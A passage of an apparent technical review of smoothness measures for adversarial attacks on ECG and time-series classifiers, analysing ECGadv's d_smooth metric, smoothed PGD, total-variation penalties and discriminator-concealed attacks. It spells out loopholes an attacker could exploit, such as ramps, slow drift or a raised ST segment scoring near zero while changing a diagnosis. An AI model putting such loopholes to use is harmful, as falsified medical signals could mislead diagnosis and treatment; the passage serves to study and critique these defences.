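In *Visual Stenography*, Proma, Correll and colleagues (2025) varied the noise in nine charts of real data. Twenty engineering students with research experience in visualisation redrew the charts on a tablet while the originals stayed in view. Each chart had one of five noise levels, ranging from no added noise to noise with more than half the amplitude of the signal. The students knew they did not have to copy the charts exactly and should emphasise whatever seemed significant to them.

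Of the 180 drawings, 115 kept the noise along with the other main features, 29 dropped only the noise, 33 reduced the chart to its trend, and three fitted no group. People copied trends and prominent peaks fairly accurately, but they indicated the noise without copying it accurately. Even when a coder judged that a drawing matched the noise "very well", its line was generally less complex than the original. Six months later, 12 of the students ranked four features of line charts by importance. Most put the trend first, and noise consistently came last.

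These results suggest that people notice roughness but give it little weight. Nearly two-thirds of the students' drawings included it, yet the students considered it the least important part of a chart. Their priorities also depended on what the data was used for. One student, who had used microscopy data to assess a microscope's performance, said that noise was the essential feature for that task. Someone checking an ECG for tampering would have a similar reason to look at noise.

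The drawings also give some direct evidence that L2 distance can disagree with human judgment. Proma and colleagues compared the trend of each drawing with the trend of its original, both by eye and by L2 distance. Some drawings that preserved the trend very well by eye had a large L2 distance, and some that did not preserve it at all had a small one. Part of the mismatch may come from the processing that turned pen strokes into series.

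### Ranking curves and noticing a change

Choosing the closest match among clearly different curves is a different task from spotting a faint change to one curve. A measure can predict people's judgements well in the first task and fail in the second, because it may rank large differences correctly but miss small ones.

This happens with DTW in the pulse example. DTW gives the same distance from the original for the zigzag and for its rearrangement into a single step down, with or without z-normalisation, because stretching time cannot bring any altered reading closer to an original value than it already is. DTW agreed best with people in both ranking studies, yet here it does not distinguish a jagged change from a smooth one.

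Mannino and Abouzied's distance has a similar weakness. Their tool, Qetch, cuts both curves at their peaks and troughs, then scores how much each piece of the sketch needs stretching and how well its shape fits afterwards. When 16 people rated the top ten results for their queries, they clearly preferred Qetch's to DTW's, though only Qetch's results came with smoothing, which may have helped. But Qetch smooths the data before matching and merges very small rises and falls into their neighbours, including any in the sketch that are less than 1% of its height. A low sawtooth would therefore add almost nothing to the distance, however many teeth it had. This is sensible in a search tool, because people who sketch a pattern don't care about such detail, but an attacker could exploit it. Mannino and Abouzied advise against using their distance to compare one recorded series with another.

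The display probably affects whether people notice a difference more than how they rank curves by similarity. Gogolou and colleagues drew every curve 60 pixels high, so a change of less than 1/60 of the vertical range (about 1.7%) would have moved a line by less than a pixel. They expect a shorter chart to hide small patterns and emphasise large peaks, but they did not test this. Curves that differ in their main peaks would still look different on a small chart, but a faint sawtooth could disappear. A thick line can also hide a zigzag that a thin one would show, though none of these experiments compared line widths.

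### How far the two studies support *ECGadv*

Chen and colleagues were right that people do not compare curves simply point by point. DTW matched people's choices better than Euclidean distance did, both in Eichmann and Zgraggen's study and on the EEG line charts in Gogolou and colleagues' study. The difference was moderate, though. Euclidean distance did as well as DTW on some of Eichmann and Zgraggen's drawings, and participants who saw the EEG line charts chose the best Euclidean match about half as often as the best DTW match.

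The studies give much less support to the complaint in *ECGadv* about the rows of tiny peaks that L2 attacks leave. DTW's advantage came from allowing for differences in timing. Neither study tested whether people notice a jagged change more easily than a smooth one of the same size, whether a curve looked natural, or whether it still belonged to the same diagnostic class. On their own, the two studies would support replacing L2 with DTW. Chen and colleagues instead chose a measure that scores the smoothness of the perturbation. Support for that choice has to come from tests in which people look at altered signals.

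## The smoothness metric

Chen and colleagues designed their smoothness metric, d_smooth, to keep rows of tiny peaks out of altered ECGs. An Lp norm adds up how far each reading moves, while d_smooth depends on how differently neighbouring readings move. When two neighbours rise by the same amount, the line between them keeps its slope. When one rises and the next falls, the line gets a new kink.

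### Definition

The first step takes the difference between each entry of δ and the one before it, uᵢ = δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁, so n readings give n − 1 differences. The second step takes the variance of those differences, which is their average squared distance from their own mean:

d_smooth(δ) = var(u₂, u₃, …, uₙ).

Some software divides by n − 2 instead of n − 1 when it averages. That matters for six readings but not for 9,000, and the figures here use n − 1. The pulse example gives these scores:

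| Altered version | Differences between neighbours in δ | Mean difference | d_smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zigzag | −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.0384 |
| Shift | 0, −1, 2, −1, 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

For the zigzag, every squared difference is 0.04, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.0016, leaves 0.0384. For the shift, the squared differences add up to 6, and dividing by 5 gives 1.2.

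d_smooth separates the offset from the zigzag, whereas every Lp norm gives them the same value. It also depends on the order of the perturbation's values in time. Rearranging the zigzag's perturbation into a single step down, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), lowers the score to 0.0064, a sixth of what it was.

The metric does not address the other complaint about Lp norms, that they treat a harmless delay as a large change. Deleting the pulse scores 0.4 and shifting it by one step scores 1.2, three times as much, whereas the squared L2 norm of the shift is only twice that of the deletion. Shifting the pulse by two steps scores 0.8, less than shifting it by one, because in the one-step shift the fall and the rise in δ are adjacent and produce a single difference of 2, whose square is 4. Any budget that allows the one-step shift also allows a zigzag of amplitude 0.56, almost the same as the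 0.57 permitted by an L2 budget that allows the shift.

Chen and colleagues also tried a combined version that adds a little of the squared L2 norm:

d_smooth,L2(δ) = d_smooth(δ) + 0.01 · ‖δ‖₂².

In the pulse example this gives 0.0006 for the offset, 0.039 for the zigzag and 1.22 for the shift.

### Why it is cheap to compute

The differences telescope: when they are added together, everything cancels except δₙ − δ₁. Their mean is therefore (δₙ − δ₁)/(n − 1), and the score becomes

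d_smooth(δ) = (u₂² + u₃² + … + uₙ²)/(n − 1) − ((δₙ − δ₁)/(n − 1))².

This is a quadratic form, so every term in its expansion is a constant times the product of two entries of δ. Computing it takes one subtraction per pair of neighbouring entries and a few running totals, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the signal.

The gradient is just as easy. For any entry except the first and last,

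∂d_smooth/∂δⱼ = (2/(n − 1)) · (2δⱼ − δⱼ₋₁ − δⱼ₊₁).

The bracket is twice the gap between δⱼ and the average of its two neighbours. A step that lowers the score therefore pulls each entry towards that average, which flattens isolated peaks. The calculation for each entry uses only that entry and its neighbours, so a graphics processor can work on all entries at once. Chen and colleagues chose the metric partly for this reason, since soft-DTW, the differentiable version of dynamic time warping, takes time quadratic in the series length.

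Because the form is quadratic, doubling δ quadruples the score. The score therefore violates the triangle inequality, but its square root, the standard deviation of the differences, satisfies it. The square root is a seminorm, meaning it has all the properties of a norm except that it can be zero for a nonzero perturbation. With the square root, a certificate around one recording carries over to its neighbours, as described earlier for true metrics.

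Because of the same scaling, a low score can mean that a perturbation is smooth or just that it is small. Halving the height of the zigzag cuts its score to a quarter but leaves it just as jagged. In 1970, Bo Hjorth used a related quantity, "mobility", to describe EEGs. It divides the variance of a signal's slope by the variance of the signal and takes the square root, which cancels the height and leaves only the roughness. An attacker needs a perturbation that is both small and smooth, which is a reason not to divide, but without the division "smoothness" is a slightly misleading name.

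### Straight ramps also score zero

Chen and colleagues wrongly state that when d_smooth is 0, δ should be a constant, so that the altered signal keeps the pattern of the original. d_smooth is the variance of the differences between consecutive values of δ, so it is 0 whenever those differences are all equal, even if they are not zero. In that case, δ rises or falls by the same amount at every reading.

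For example, the ramp δ = (−0.25, −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25) has consecutive differences of 0.1, so its score is 0. Adding it to the pulse gives (−0.25, −0.15, 0.95, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25), in which the flat stretches on either side of the pulse now slope upwards. The ramp's L2 norm is 0.42, well above the zigzag's 0.245. A ramp a hundred times as steep would hide the pulse and still score 0. Straight lines, including level ones, are the only perturbations that score 0.

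The mistake comes from using the variance, which subtracts the mean difference. Without that subtraction, the average squared difference would be zero only for constants. On a long recording, though, this correction would hardly matter. A ramp that climbs 2 millivolts over 9,000 readings rises by about 0.0002 millivolts per reading, so its average squared difference is about 0.00000005, which is too small to constrain an attacker.

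Treating a straight line as perfectly smooth is also common. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) use a score that is zero on straight lines and describe that as the expected result. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) propose a measure for images that compares each pixel with straight-line estimates from its neighbours, so an even slope also gets the best possible score, apart from edge effects. The problem is Chen and colleagues' further inference that a smooth perturbation leaves the pattern unchanged.

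The set of perturbations with d_smooth below some budget is unbounded, because it contains ramps and offsets of every size. A network could be robust over the whole set only if no ramp or offset, however large, changed its prediction. A defender therefore has to combine the metric with a separate limit on perturbation size.

### Slow changes are almost free

Any perturbation is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, so the score of a single sine wave shows which frequencies the metric penalises. *Lecture 13*, a set of slides by Hasegawa-Johnson for a signal-processing course, shows that taking differences between neighbouring readings turns a sine wave into another of the same frequency, with its height multiplied by 2 sin(ω/2), where ω is the angle the wave advances per reading. This factor is 0 for a constant and 2 for a signal that alternates at every reading, like the zigzag.

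For a wave of frequency f, recorded s times a second, ω is 2πf/s. If the wave has amplitude A, its differences have amplitude 2A·sin(πf/s). The variance of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude, so

d_smooth ≈ 2A² · sin²(πf/s).

The formula is exact only for whole cycles on an endless recording, but on thousands of readings the error is small.

At 300 readings a second, sin²(πf/s) is 0.25 for a frequency of 50 Hz and about 0.00011 for 1 Hz. A 50 Hz wave scores about 2,280 times as much as a 1 Hz wave with the same amplitude, although the two have the same L2 norm. The 1 Hz wave would need 48 times the amplitude to get the same score. At low frequencies the score grows roughly with the square of the frequency, so a 10 Hz wave scores about 100 times as much as a 1 Hz wave.

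The score also depends on the recorder's sampling rate. When the rate doubles to 600 readings a second, neighbouring readings are closer together in time and differ less, so the same slow wave gets about a quarter of the score. Its squared L2 norm doubles because there are twice as many readings. A budget chosen for one device therefore does not carry over to one with a different sampling rate, even if the printed curves look identical.

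### Hard cases on an ECG

For example, a thirty-second ECG recording might have 9,000 readings and 30 beats, with a spike in each beat that climbs 1 millivolt over 12 readings and falls back over the next 12. The table gives the scores of five changes to this recording and, for each, the amplitude of a hum at 50 Hz (the frequency of mains electricity in Europe) that would score the same.

| Change to the recording | d_smooth | 50 Hz hum with the same score |
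|---|---|---|
| A ramp that climbs 2 mV from start to finish | 0 | none |
| A 0.3 Hz drift of 0.15 mV up and down | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0009 mV |
| The ST segment 0.1 mV higher in every beat | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0033 mV |
| A single reading 1 mV higher | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.021 mV |
| Every spike a tenth of a second late | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.047 mV |

At a scale of ten millimetres per millivolt, the drift in the second row moves the line 1.5 millimetres in each direction, while the hum with the same score moves it about 0.01 millimetres.

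The size of that drift is realistic. *A novel approach for denoising electrocardiogram signals to detect cardiovascular diseases* (2024) puts baseline wander (slow drift in an ECG) at 0.15 to 0.3 Hz and 15% of the recording's peak-to-peak height. *High-Reliability Signal Quality Validation for Biosignals Using Sensor Fusion and Software Indices* (2026) attributes it in wearable devices mainly to breathing, slow body movements, changes at the electrodes and gradual slipping of the sensor. This is one reason to let drift through, since a recording that wanders like this looks natural and a cardiologist would probably attribute the drift to the patient's breathing.

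An ECG with a smooth perturbation may still lose its correct label. Doctors look for signs that the heart is short of blood in the ST segment, the stretch between the main spike of a heartbeat and the T wave. *Comparison of Baseline Wander Removal Techniques considering the Preservation of ST Changes* notes that the guidelines rely on small changes in this segment. Even a minor fluctuation of the baseline can determine whether a patient is diagnosed with a STEMI, a heart attack with a raised ST segment, and therefore which treatment they receive.

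A direct change of this kind gets a very low score, as the third row of the table shows. Suppose that in every beat the line rises by 0.1 millivolts (one small square on ECG paper) over 12 readings, stays there for a tenth of a second and comes down over another 12. A hum with the same score would move the line by a thirtieth of a millimetre, which is too little for anyone to see. Squared L2 scores the raised segment more than 200 times as high as that hum, so L2 is the better guide to the diagnosis here.

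Many devices remove slow drift before they analyse an ECG, usually with a high-pass filter, which blocks everything below a chosen frequency. This would limit an attacker who relied on drift. *A Hierarchical Method for Removal of Baseline Drift from Biomedical Signals* explains that such a filter cannot completely separate drift from heartbeat, because the ECG itself has components down to about 0.05 Hz. A filter set high enough to remove all the drift also removes some of the signal. A filter set to remove drift caused by breathing would leave most of a raised ST segment in place, because that change repeats with every beat.

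The spike in the fourth row, a single altered reading, scores low because d_smooth averages its two large differences, one up and one down, with thousands of zeros from the rest of the recording. A permanent jump of 1 millivolt scores about half as much as the spike, because it contains only one large difference. In an hour-long recording, the spike would score 120 times less. Yet a lone spike as tall as a heartbeat is easy to spot. Pialla and colleagues argue that in time series generally, changing one data point enough to fool a network takes an extreme value, which makes the change very noticeable. The L2 norm has a similar weakness, since the hum in the fourth row has a larger L2 norm than the spike. An L∞ cap would exclude the spike.

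The delay in the last row scores highest, although it might be the most harmless of the five. A budget large enough to allow it would also allow a 0.3 Hz drift of 7.5 millivolts, which would swing the line 75 millimetres up and down the page. Erasing every spike would use only half of that budget.

None of these scores depends on the original signal, because x does not appear in the formula. A ripple gets the same score on the flat line between two beats as on the steep side of a spike, though people are likely to judge the two differently. Pialla and colleagues say that a sawtooth is easy to detect on a smooth series. On a steep stretch, the signal's much larger movements could mask it. The score is also the same for δ and −δ, so erasing every P wave scores the same as doubling its height, even though erasing them can change the diagnosis and doubling them might draw no comment. For P waves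 0.1 millivolts high and a tenth of a second wide, either change scores about the same as the raised ST segment.

### What z-normalisation and an L2 term repair

If the network z-normalises its input, giving offsets a score of zero is harmless. Normalisation does not remove a ramp, though. The pulse with the ramp becomes roughly (−1.07, −0.81, 2.01, −0.30, −0.04, 0.21), which still slopes where the original was flat.

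Chen and colleagues' rule that altered ECGs keep mean 0 and variance 1 also somewhat limits drift. Since the total variance is fixed, adding drift means shrinking the heartbeats. A drift with a tenth of the original variance shrinks every beat by about 5%, which increases d_smooth because it changes the steep sides of the spikes. The limit is loose, though, and smaller drifts still have a very low d_smooth.

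Adding any positive multiple of the squared L2 norm to the smoothness score means that only δ = 0 scores zero. The square root of the combined score is then a true norm, and the permitted region is bounded. With a weight of 0.01 on the squared L2 term, a combined score of B means that no reading has moved by more than √(B/0.01) = 10√B. In the pulse example, the ramp's score rises from 0 to 0.00175.

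On a real ECG with 9,000 readings, the combined distance as printed is almost pure L2, and a 50 Hz wave scores only 1% more than a 1 Hz wave. This happens because the squared L2 norm is a sum over all the readings, while d_smooth is an average. The squared difference between two numbers is never more than twice the sum of their squares, so d_smooth is at most 4‖δ‖₂²/(n − 1). At n = 9,000, the L2 term, 0.01·‖δ‖₂², is therefore at least 22 times as large as d_smooth for any perturbation.

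The balance would be more sensible if the squared L2 norm were averaged too. The L2 part would dominate below about 5 Hz and the smoothness part above it, and a 50 Hz wave would score 97 times as high as a 1 Hz wave. Chen and colleagues show one recording in which the combined attack looks less jagged than the L2 attack but more jagged than the d_smooth attack. This fits averaging better than it fits the printed formula. But it is only one recording, and the formula also gives L2 a hundredth of its usual weight, which alone could change the result.

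However the terms are scaled, the combined distance depends only on δ and still gives a delay a high score. Limiting the amplitude helps with neither problem.

### The attack experiment of 2020

*ECGadv* (Chen and colleagues, April 2020) tested the distances on a 34-layer residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry the signal past groups of layers. The network's design came from an earlier study of irregular heart rhythms that used private data. Another group had rebuilt the network for the public recordings of the 2017 competition and released the code.

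Chen and colleagues attacked only the 6,081 recordings, out of 8,528, that the network classified correctly: 3,886 with a normal rhythm, 447 with atrial fibrillation, 1,488 with another rhythm and 260 that were mostly noise. To measure success rates, they used the first 360 from each of the three rhythm classes and the first 220 noisy ones, 1,300 in all. They tried to make the network misclassify each recording as each of the three other classes, which gave 12 pairs of source and target classes and 3,900 attacks for each distance measure.

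The attack was white-box and used the penalty form given earlier. An optimiser called Adam adjusted the signal step by step, with the same settings for all three distances. Soft-DTW was too slow to include. The success rates imply these numbers of failures:

| Original class → target class | Attacks | Failures, squared L2 | Failures, d_smooth | Failures, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation → normal | 360 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
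| Other rhythm → normal | 360 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Other rhythm → atrial fibrillation | 360 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise → normal | 220 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The other eight pairs | 2,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with squared L2, 99.97% with d_smooth and 100% with the combined distance. Of the 31 failures with squared L2, 29 were attempts to get a recording classified as normal, so that was slightly harder to do with this distance.

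These figures show that an attacker using d_smooth can still fool the network nearly every time. They are much weaker evidence about how the three distances compare. The attack penalizes distortion but does not cap it, so a success rate near 100% does not mean that a small change was enough.

The few extra failures under L2 may also come from the difference in scale between the two distances. For any perturbation of a 9,000-reading signal, the squared L2 norm is more than 2,200 times d_smooth. With identical settings, the L2 distance was therefore penalised far more heavily, and some attacks would have stopped before fooling the classifier unless the search over the penalty weight fully corrected for this. A fair comparison would count successes with the budgets set so that people found the altered recordings equally hard to notice under both distances.

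### Is fast oscillation really easier to see?

Later researchers have not adopted d_smooth, the metric in *ECGadv*, as a standard. Pialla and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had found no suitable smoothness measure in the literature, and borrowed one from spline smoothing, a method of fitting flexible curves. Duhme and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were no established quantitative smoothness measures for adversarial perturbations, and proposed three for images.

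Pialla and colleagues score smoothness by averaging (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)² over the series. The expression in parentheses takes differences twice, so the score measures bends in the line rather than slopes. It also applies the frequency factor twice, so at 300 readings a second a 50 Hz wave scores about 5 million times as much as a 1 Hz wave of the same amplitude. If the score were used to limit attacks, it would constrain slow drift even less than d_smooth does. Pialla and colleagues use it only to compare how smooth different series are, where this matters less.

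Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, reject the assumption behind d_smooth. They argue that people notice slow components more than fast ones, because a slow component appears as a shift in level while a fast one looks like ordinary noise. Their attack concentrates on the stretch of the series that best distinguishes its class. It splits the perturbation into frequencies, deletes the lowest ones and scales up the rest to restore the L2 norm. d_smooth encourages nearly the opposite. A square wave of ±0.1 that flips every 50 readings scores about 0.0008, while a zigzag of the same height scores 0.04. Gu and colleagues would expect the square wave to be more conspicuous.

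Both sides could be right about different charts. If a screen shows 9,000 readings in 1,500 columns of pixels, six readings share each column, so a low zigzag only makes the line look thicker, while a jump in level remains visible. Zooming in on a single beat would make the zigzag visible too.

Gu and colleagues support their view mainly with intuition and a pair of example plots. They report that their attack reduces the size of the perturbation by about 17.4% at a comparable success rate. But they measure size with the L2 norm, which is the same for a slow and a fast wave of equal height, so the result cannot show which wave people notice. Chen and colleagues asked people, who mostly judged the recordings made with d_smooth to be closer to the originals than those made with L2.

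## Other ways to keep a perturbation smooth

Chen and colleagues include d_smooth as a penalty in the quantity that their attack minimises. An attacker can also restrict the search to perturbations that are smooth by construction, or run an ordinary attack and compute a smoothness score afterwards.

A penalty discourages roughness but doesn't forbid it, so a sharp peak will remain if it pushes the network far enough towards the wrong class. A restriction excludes such peaks from every altered recording, but some attacks then fail because no permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. A score computed afterwards doesn't affect the perturbation, although an attacker can use it to discard rough results. None of these methods ensures that the original label stays correct, because a smooth perturbation can still change the diagnosis, for example by raising the ST segment.

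### Averaging neighbouring values during the attack

Han and colleagues restricted the perturbation to avoid the square-edged steps that PGD leaves on an ECG. They described this restriction in 2019 and published it in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020).

Those steps arise because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Each iteration moves every reading up or down by the same amount, α, and clips the total change at ±ε. With Han and colleagues' settings, α = 1 and ε = 10, a reading reaches the limit after ten moves in one direction. The perturbation forms a plateau at +10 or −10 where the gradient keeps the same sign along a stretch of signal, and it can jump by 20 between neighbouring readings where the sign changes.

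Han and colleagues' attack adjusts a hidden list of numbers, θ, and adds a smoothed copy of it to the signal:

x_adv = x + (1/5) · [θ ⊛ K₁ + θ ⊛ K₂ + … + θ ⊛ K₅].

The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Each K is a Gaussian kernel, whose weights add up to 1 and fall off from the centre in a bell shape. The five kernels cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 readings, with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The attack runs 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting perturbation, then runs 40 more steps on θ, clipping it at ±10.

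Convolution is linear, so averaging the five smoothed copies is the same as smoothing once with the average of the five kernels. This kernel spans 19 readings, or about 63 milliseconds at 300 readings a second, and its largest weight is 0.165. A jump of 20 in θ therefore becomes a climb in 19 steps, none larger than 3.3. No θ within the limits can make neighbouring entries of δ differ by more than 3.3. A zigzag of ±10 shrinks to about ±0.4, and a lone spike of 10 becomes a bump 1.7 high.

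Han and colleagues smooth the perturbation inside the search, so each step raises the loss on the signal that the network will receive. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would also remove the jumps, but it might also remove what fooled the network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) tested an attack that instead smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel and then takes its sign. The altered pen strokes still jittered, because taking the sign brings the jumps back.

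Unlike a d_smooth penalty, Han and colleagues' restriction applies equally at every reading, however long the recording, and limits the size of ramps and offsets. The limit holds because a weighted average of values between −10 and 10 stays in that range. Slow drift within the range is not penalized. Like d_smooth, the restriction depends on the sampling rate, because 19 readings cover half as much time on a device that samples twice as fast.

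Han and colleagues changed the network's answer on 74% of the test ECGs it had classified correctly. Chen and colleagues' d_smooth attack succeeded almost every time, but it had no cap on amplitude and targeted a different network, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the restriction lowers the success rate.

Han and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to altered ECGs and smoothed the perturbation again. For one recording, all 1,000 noisy versions still fooled the network, and the procedure could produce new adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. A smooth perturbation evidently doesn't have to be exact to work, although the test is milder than the initial noise level suggests, because smoothing cuts the noise to a standard deviation of about 1.5.

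Black-box attacks can also use filters to smooth their perturbations. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by Lam and colleagues that uses a low-pass Hanning filter, which also averages neighbouring readings with bell-shaped weights.

### A penalty on total variation

Pialla and colleagues returned to a penalty, in an attack they had first presented in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022). Their smooth gradient method minimises

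−μ · KL + α · ‖δ‖₂ + λ · (|δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + … + |δₙ − δₙ₋₁|).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the network's class probabilities for the altered signal move away from those for the original. The minus sign rewards that movement. The last bracket is the total variation of δ, the total size of its rises and falls, which the fused lasso penalty in statistics also uses. Pialla and colleagues normally set all three weights to 1. Setting λ to 0 removes the smoothness term and gives what they call the gradient method.

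Pialla and colleagues tested both versions against InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. The version without the smoothness term had the higher success rate on almost every dataset. On two datasets, Beef and Car, they also varied λ and fooled the network on fewer series as λ grew. The success rate dropped most on datasets with very distinct classes or smooth signals, and they recommend tuning λ for each dataset.

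The smooth attack's overall success rate was about the same as that of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and clips the result, here at ±0.1. Each method did better on some datasets, and the smooth attack's perturbations usually had the smaller L2 norm. In one example from the Beef dataset, however, the smooth perturbation had the largest L2 norm of those plotted and was still the only one that Pialla and colleagues could not see.

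Pialla and colleagues also checked whether their attack changed the true class of a series. For about twenty datasets, they gave each series the class of its nearest neighbour under dynamic time warping. In most datasets, the majority of series kept their class after the attack, but in three, every altered series was assigned to the same class. They conclude that the true classes had changed in those three datasets, but such a uniform result could also mean that the nearest-neighbour classifier had failed.

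### What each formula leaves free

Smoothness penalties mostly use one of three sums:

- total variation: the sum of |δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁|;
- squared first differences: the sum of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)²;
- squared second differences: the sum of (δᵢ₊₁ − 2δᵢ + δᵢ₋₁)², which measures changes of slope, or acceleration if the signal records a position.

To impose a frequency limit, the attacker writes δ as a sum of waves and deletes those above or below a cutoff. The table shows all four applied to perturbations of height 1 in a series of 101 readings. Its last column gives the share of the squared L2 norm that lies in the upper three-quarters of the frequency range.

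| Perturbation | Total variation | Squared first differences | Squared second differences | Share in upper frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: jumps from 0 to 1 halfway | 1 | 1 | 2 | under 1% |
| Gradual step: climbs over ten readings | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| Ramp: climbs over the whole series | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Spike: one reading raised by 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | about 75% |

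Total variation gives the step, the gradual step and the ramp the same value, because each rises by 1 in total, so it doesn't discourage square edges. It does suppress sawtooth, since a zigzag of ±0.1 over the 101 readings has a total variation of 20, while a single jump from −0.1 to 0.1 has only 0.2. An attack under this penalty could still produce plateaus like those Han and colleagues wanted to remove. Total variation hardly depends on the sampling rate, because extra readings along the same climb don't increase it.

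Squaring the differences gives a smaller penalty when a change is spread over many readings, so the ramp's penalty is a hundredth of the step's. Only a constant offset has zero penalty under this measure, whereas d_smooth and second differences also give ramps zero penalty. Second differences penalise the spike most heavily relative to the step.

Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack ranked as the smoothest on average by their second-difference score, and BIM as the roughest. They also try to prove that a series with a lower score is smoother, meaning that its slope changes less abruptly. The proof fails because it compares upper limits on the two scores, which don't determine which series has the sharper bend. For example, a single spike of height 1 has a summed score of 6, while a zigzag of ±0.1 over 100 readings has about 16, although the spike's sharpest bend is five times as sharp. The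 score is still useful for measuring average smoothness, but it can miss an isolated sharp bend.

Duhme and colleagues propose another kind of score for perturbed images. They smooth the perturbation at several strengths and measure how much it changes, because a smooth perturbation should change little. The score depends on which smoothing operation they choose.

A frequency limit allows different shapes depending on whether the attacker keeps the low or the high frequencies. Keeping the low frequencies allows slow drifts of any size but removes most of a spike. A step loses less than 1% of its squared norm, so it survives with a blurred edge and some ripple around it. Gu and colleagues keep the high frequencies, using a filter that removes the lowest quarter of the range, which would be everything below 37.5 Hz on an ECG sampled 300 times a second. This filter removes nearly all of a step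 or a ramp but keeps three-quarters of a spike's squared norm and almost all of a zigzag.

Gu and colleagues also score attacks by the L2 norm of the perturbation's low-frequency part. On an ECG dataset, with a convolutional network as the target, Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack scored 5.02 and Gu and colleagues' own scored 2.27. The smooth attack's higher score follows from the definition, because a smooth perturbation consists mostly of low frequencies. It is odd that Gu and colleagues' attack doesn't score zero, since its filter should have removed the low frequencies entirely. The score may use a different cutoff from the filter.

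### Detection by a trained network

One can train a second network, called a discriminator, on original and altered signals and see how well it tells them apart. Unlike a formula, this doesn't require specifying in advance what looks suspicious.

Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell original series from altered ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The network reached 62.0% on BIM, 55.7% on the Carlini and Wagner attack, 56.5% on their own method without the smoothness term and 54.5% with it. The smoothness term therefore made their attack only slightly harder to detect. They acknowledge that a deeper network might have detected more, so the low accuracy may partly reflect a weak detector.

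Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, built the discriminator into the attack. They trained it first on strong perturbations, then repeatedly weakened the attack by 20% and continued training until accuracy fell to about 90%. The attack then tries to increase

L(f(x), y) − α · log D(x),

where L is the classifier's loss and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the signal has been altered. The second term rewards changes that lower this estimate. A variant combines the two terms through a harmonic mean, which needs no weight α.

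They tested on six datasets and four kinds of network. They measured effectiveness as 1 minus the classifier's F1 score, and concealment as 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attack | Effectiveness | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 0.861 | 0.239 |
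| Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Discriminator penalty, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Discriminator penalty, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The new attacks beat the smooth attack on both measures, but the comparison favours them. Sokerin and colleagues use the discriminator both to guide the new attacks and to score them, whereas the smooth attack was not designed to fool a discriminator. They also trained the discriminators only on attacks without these penalties, so a defender who retrained on the finished perturbations might detect many more of them. High concealment therefore shows that an attack evades a particular detector, but it is weaker evidence that a cardiologist would find the signal natural. The penalty also worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack based on random changes, perhaps because those changes have no regular pattern for a discriminator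 to learn.

Baronov and colleagues suggest that this discriminator approach could make their own attack, GENADA, less visible. Two of them, Sokerin and Zaytsev, had worked on the approach earlier. GENADA has no discriminator term. Some of its perturbations looked smoother than those of the iterative fast gradient sign method, while others were more conspicuous. One version of GENADA is trained to imitate another attack's perturbations. It can output values between −ε and +ε instead of only those two, which allows smaller jumps but doesn't enforce them.

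### Changing the timing instead of the values

Some recent constraints concern time without requiring smoothness. Forecasting models read overlapping windows of a series, so a single reading appears in several inputs. An attack that treats each window separately may give that reading a different value in each, which could not happen in a real recording. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) requires the change at a given moment to be the same in every window that includes it. A zigzag perturbation could meet this requirement, although Baronov and colleagues cite the paper as an example of temporal smoothness.

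Tamura and colleagues attack networks that recognise handwriting from the successive positions of a pen tip. Their attack inserts and deletes points instead of adding noise. Each step inserts a point midway between two neighbours in a stretch that contributes little to the network's answer and deletes the point that contributes most, so the number of points stays the same. The attack estimates these contributions from gradients inside the network and repeats the edits until the answer changes or it reaches a limit.

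Inserting a midpoint doesn't alter the visible stroke, because the new point lies on the line already drawn between its neighbours. Deleting a point can cut a corner, and many deletions close together can distort the character. On handwritten digits, the altered images scored 0.746 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The Carlini and Wagner attack scored 0.760, and six other noise-based attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Tamura and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

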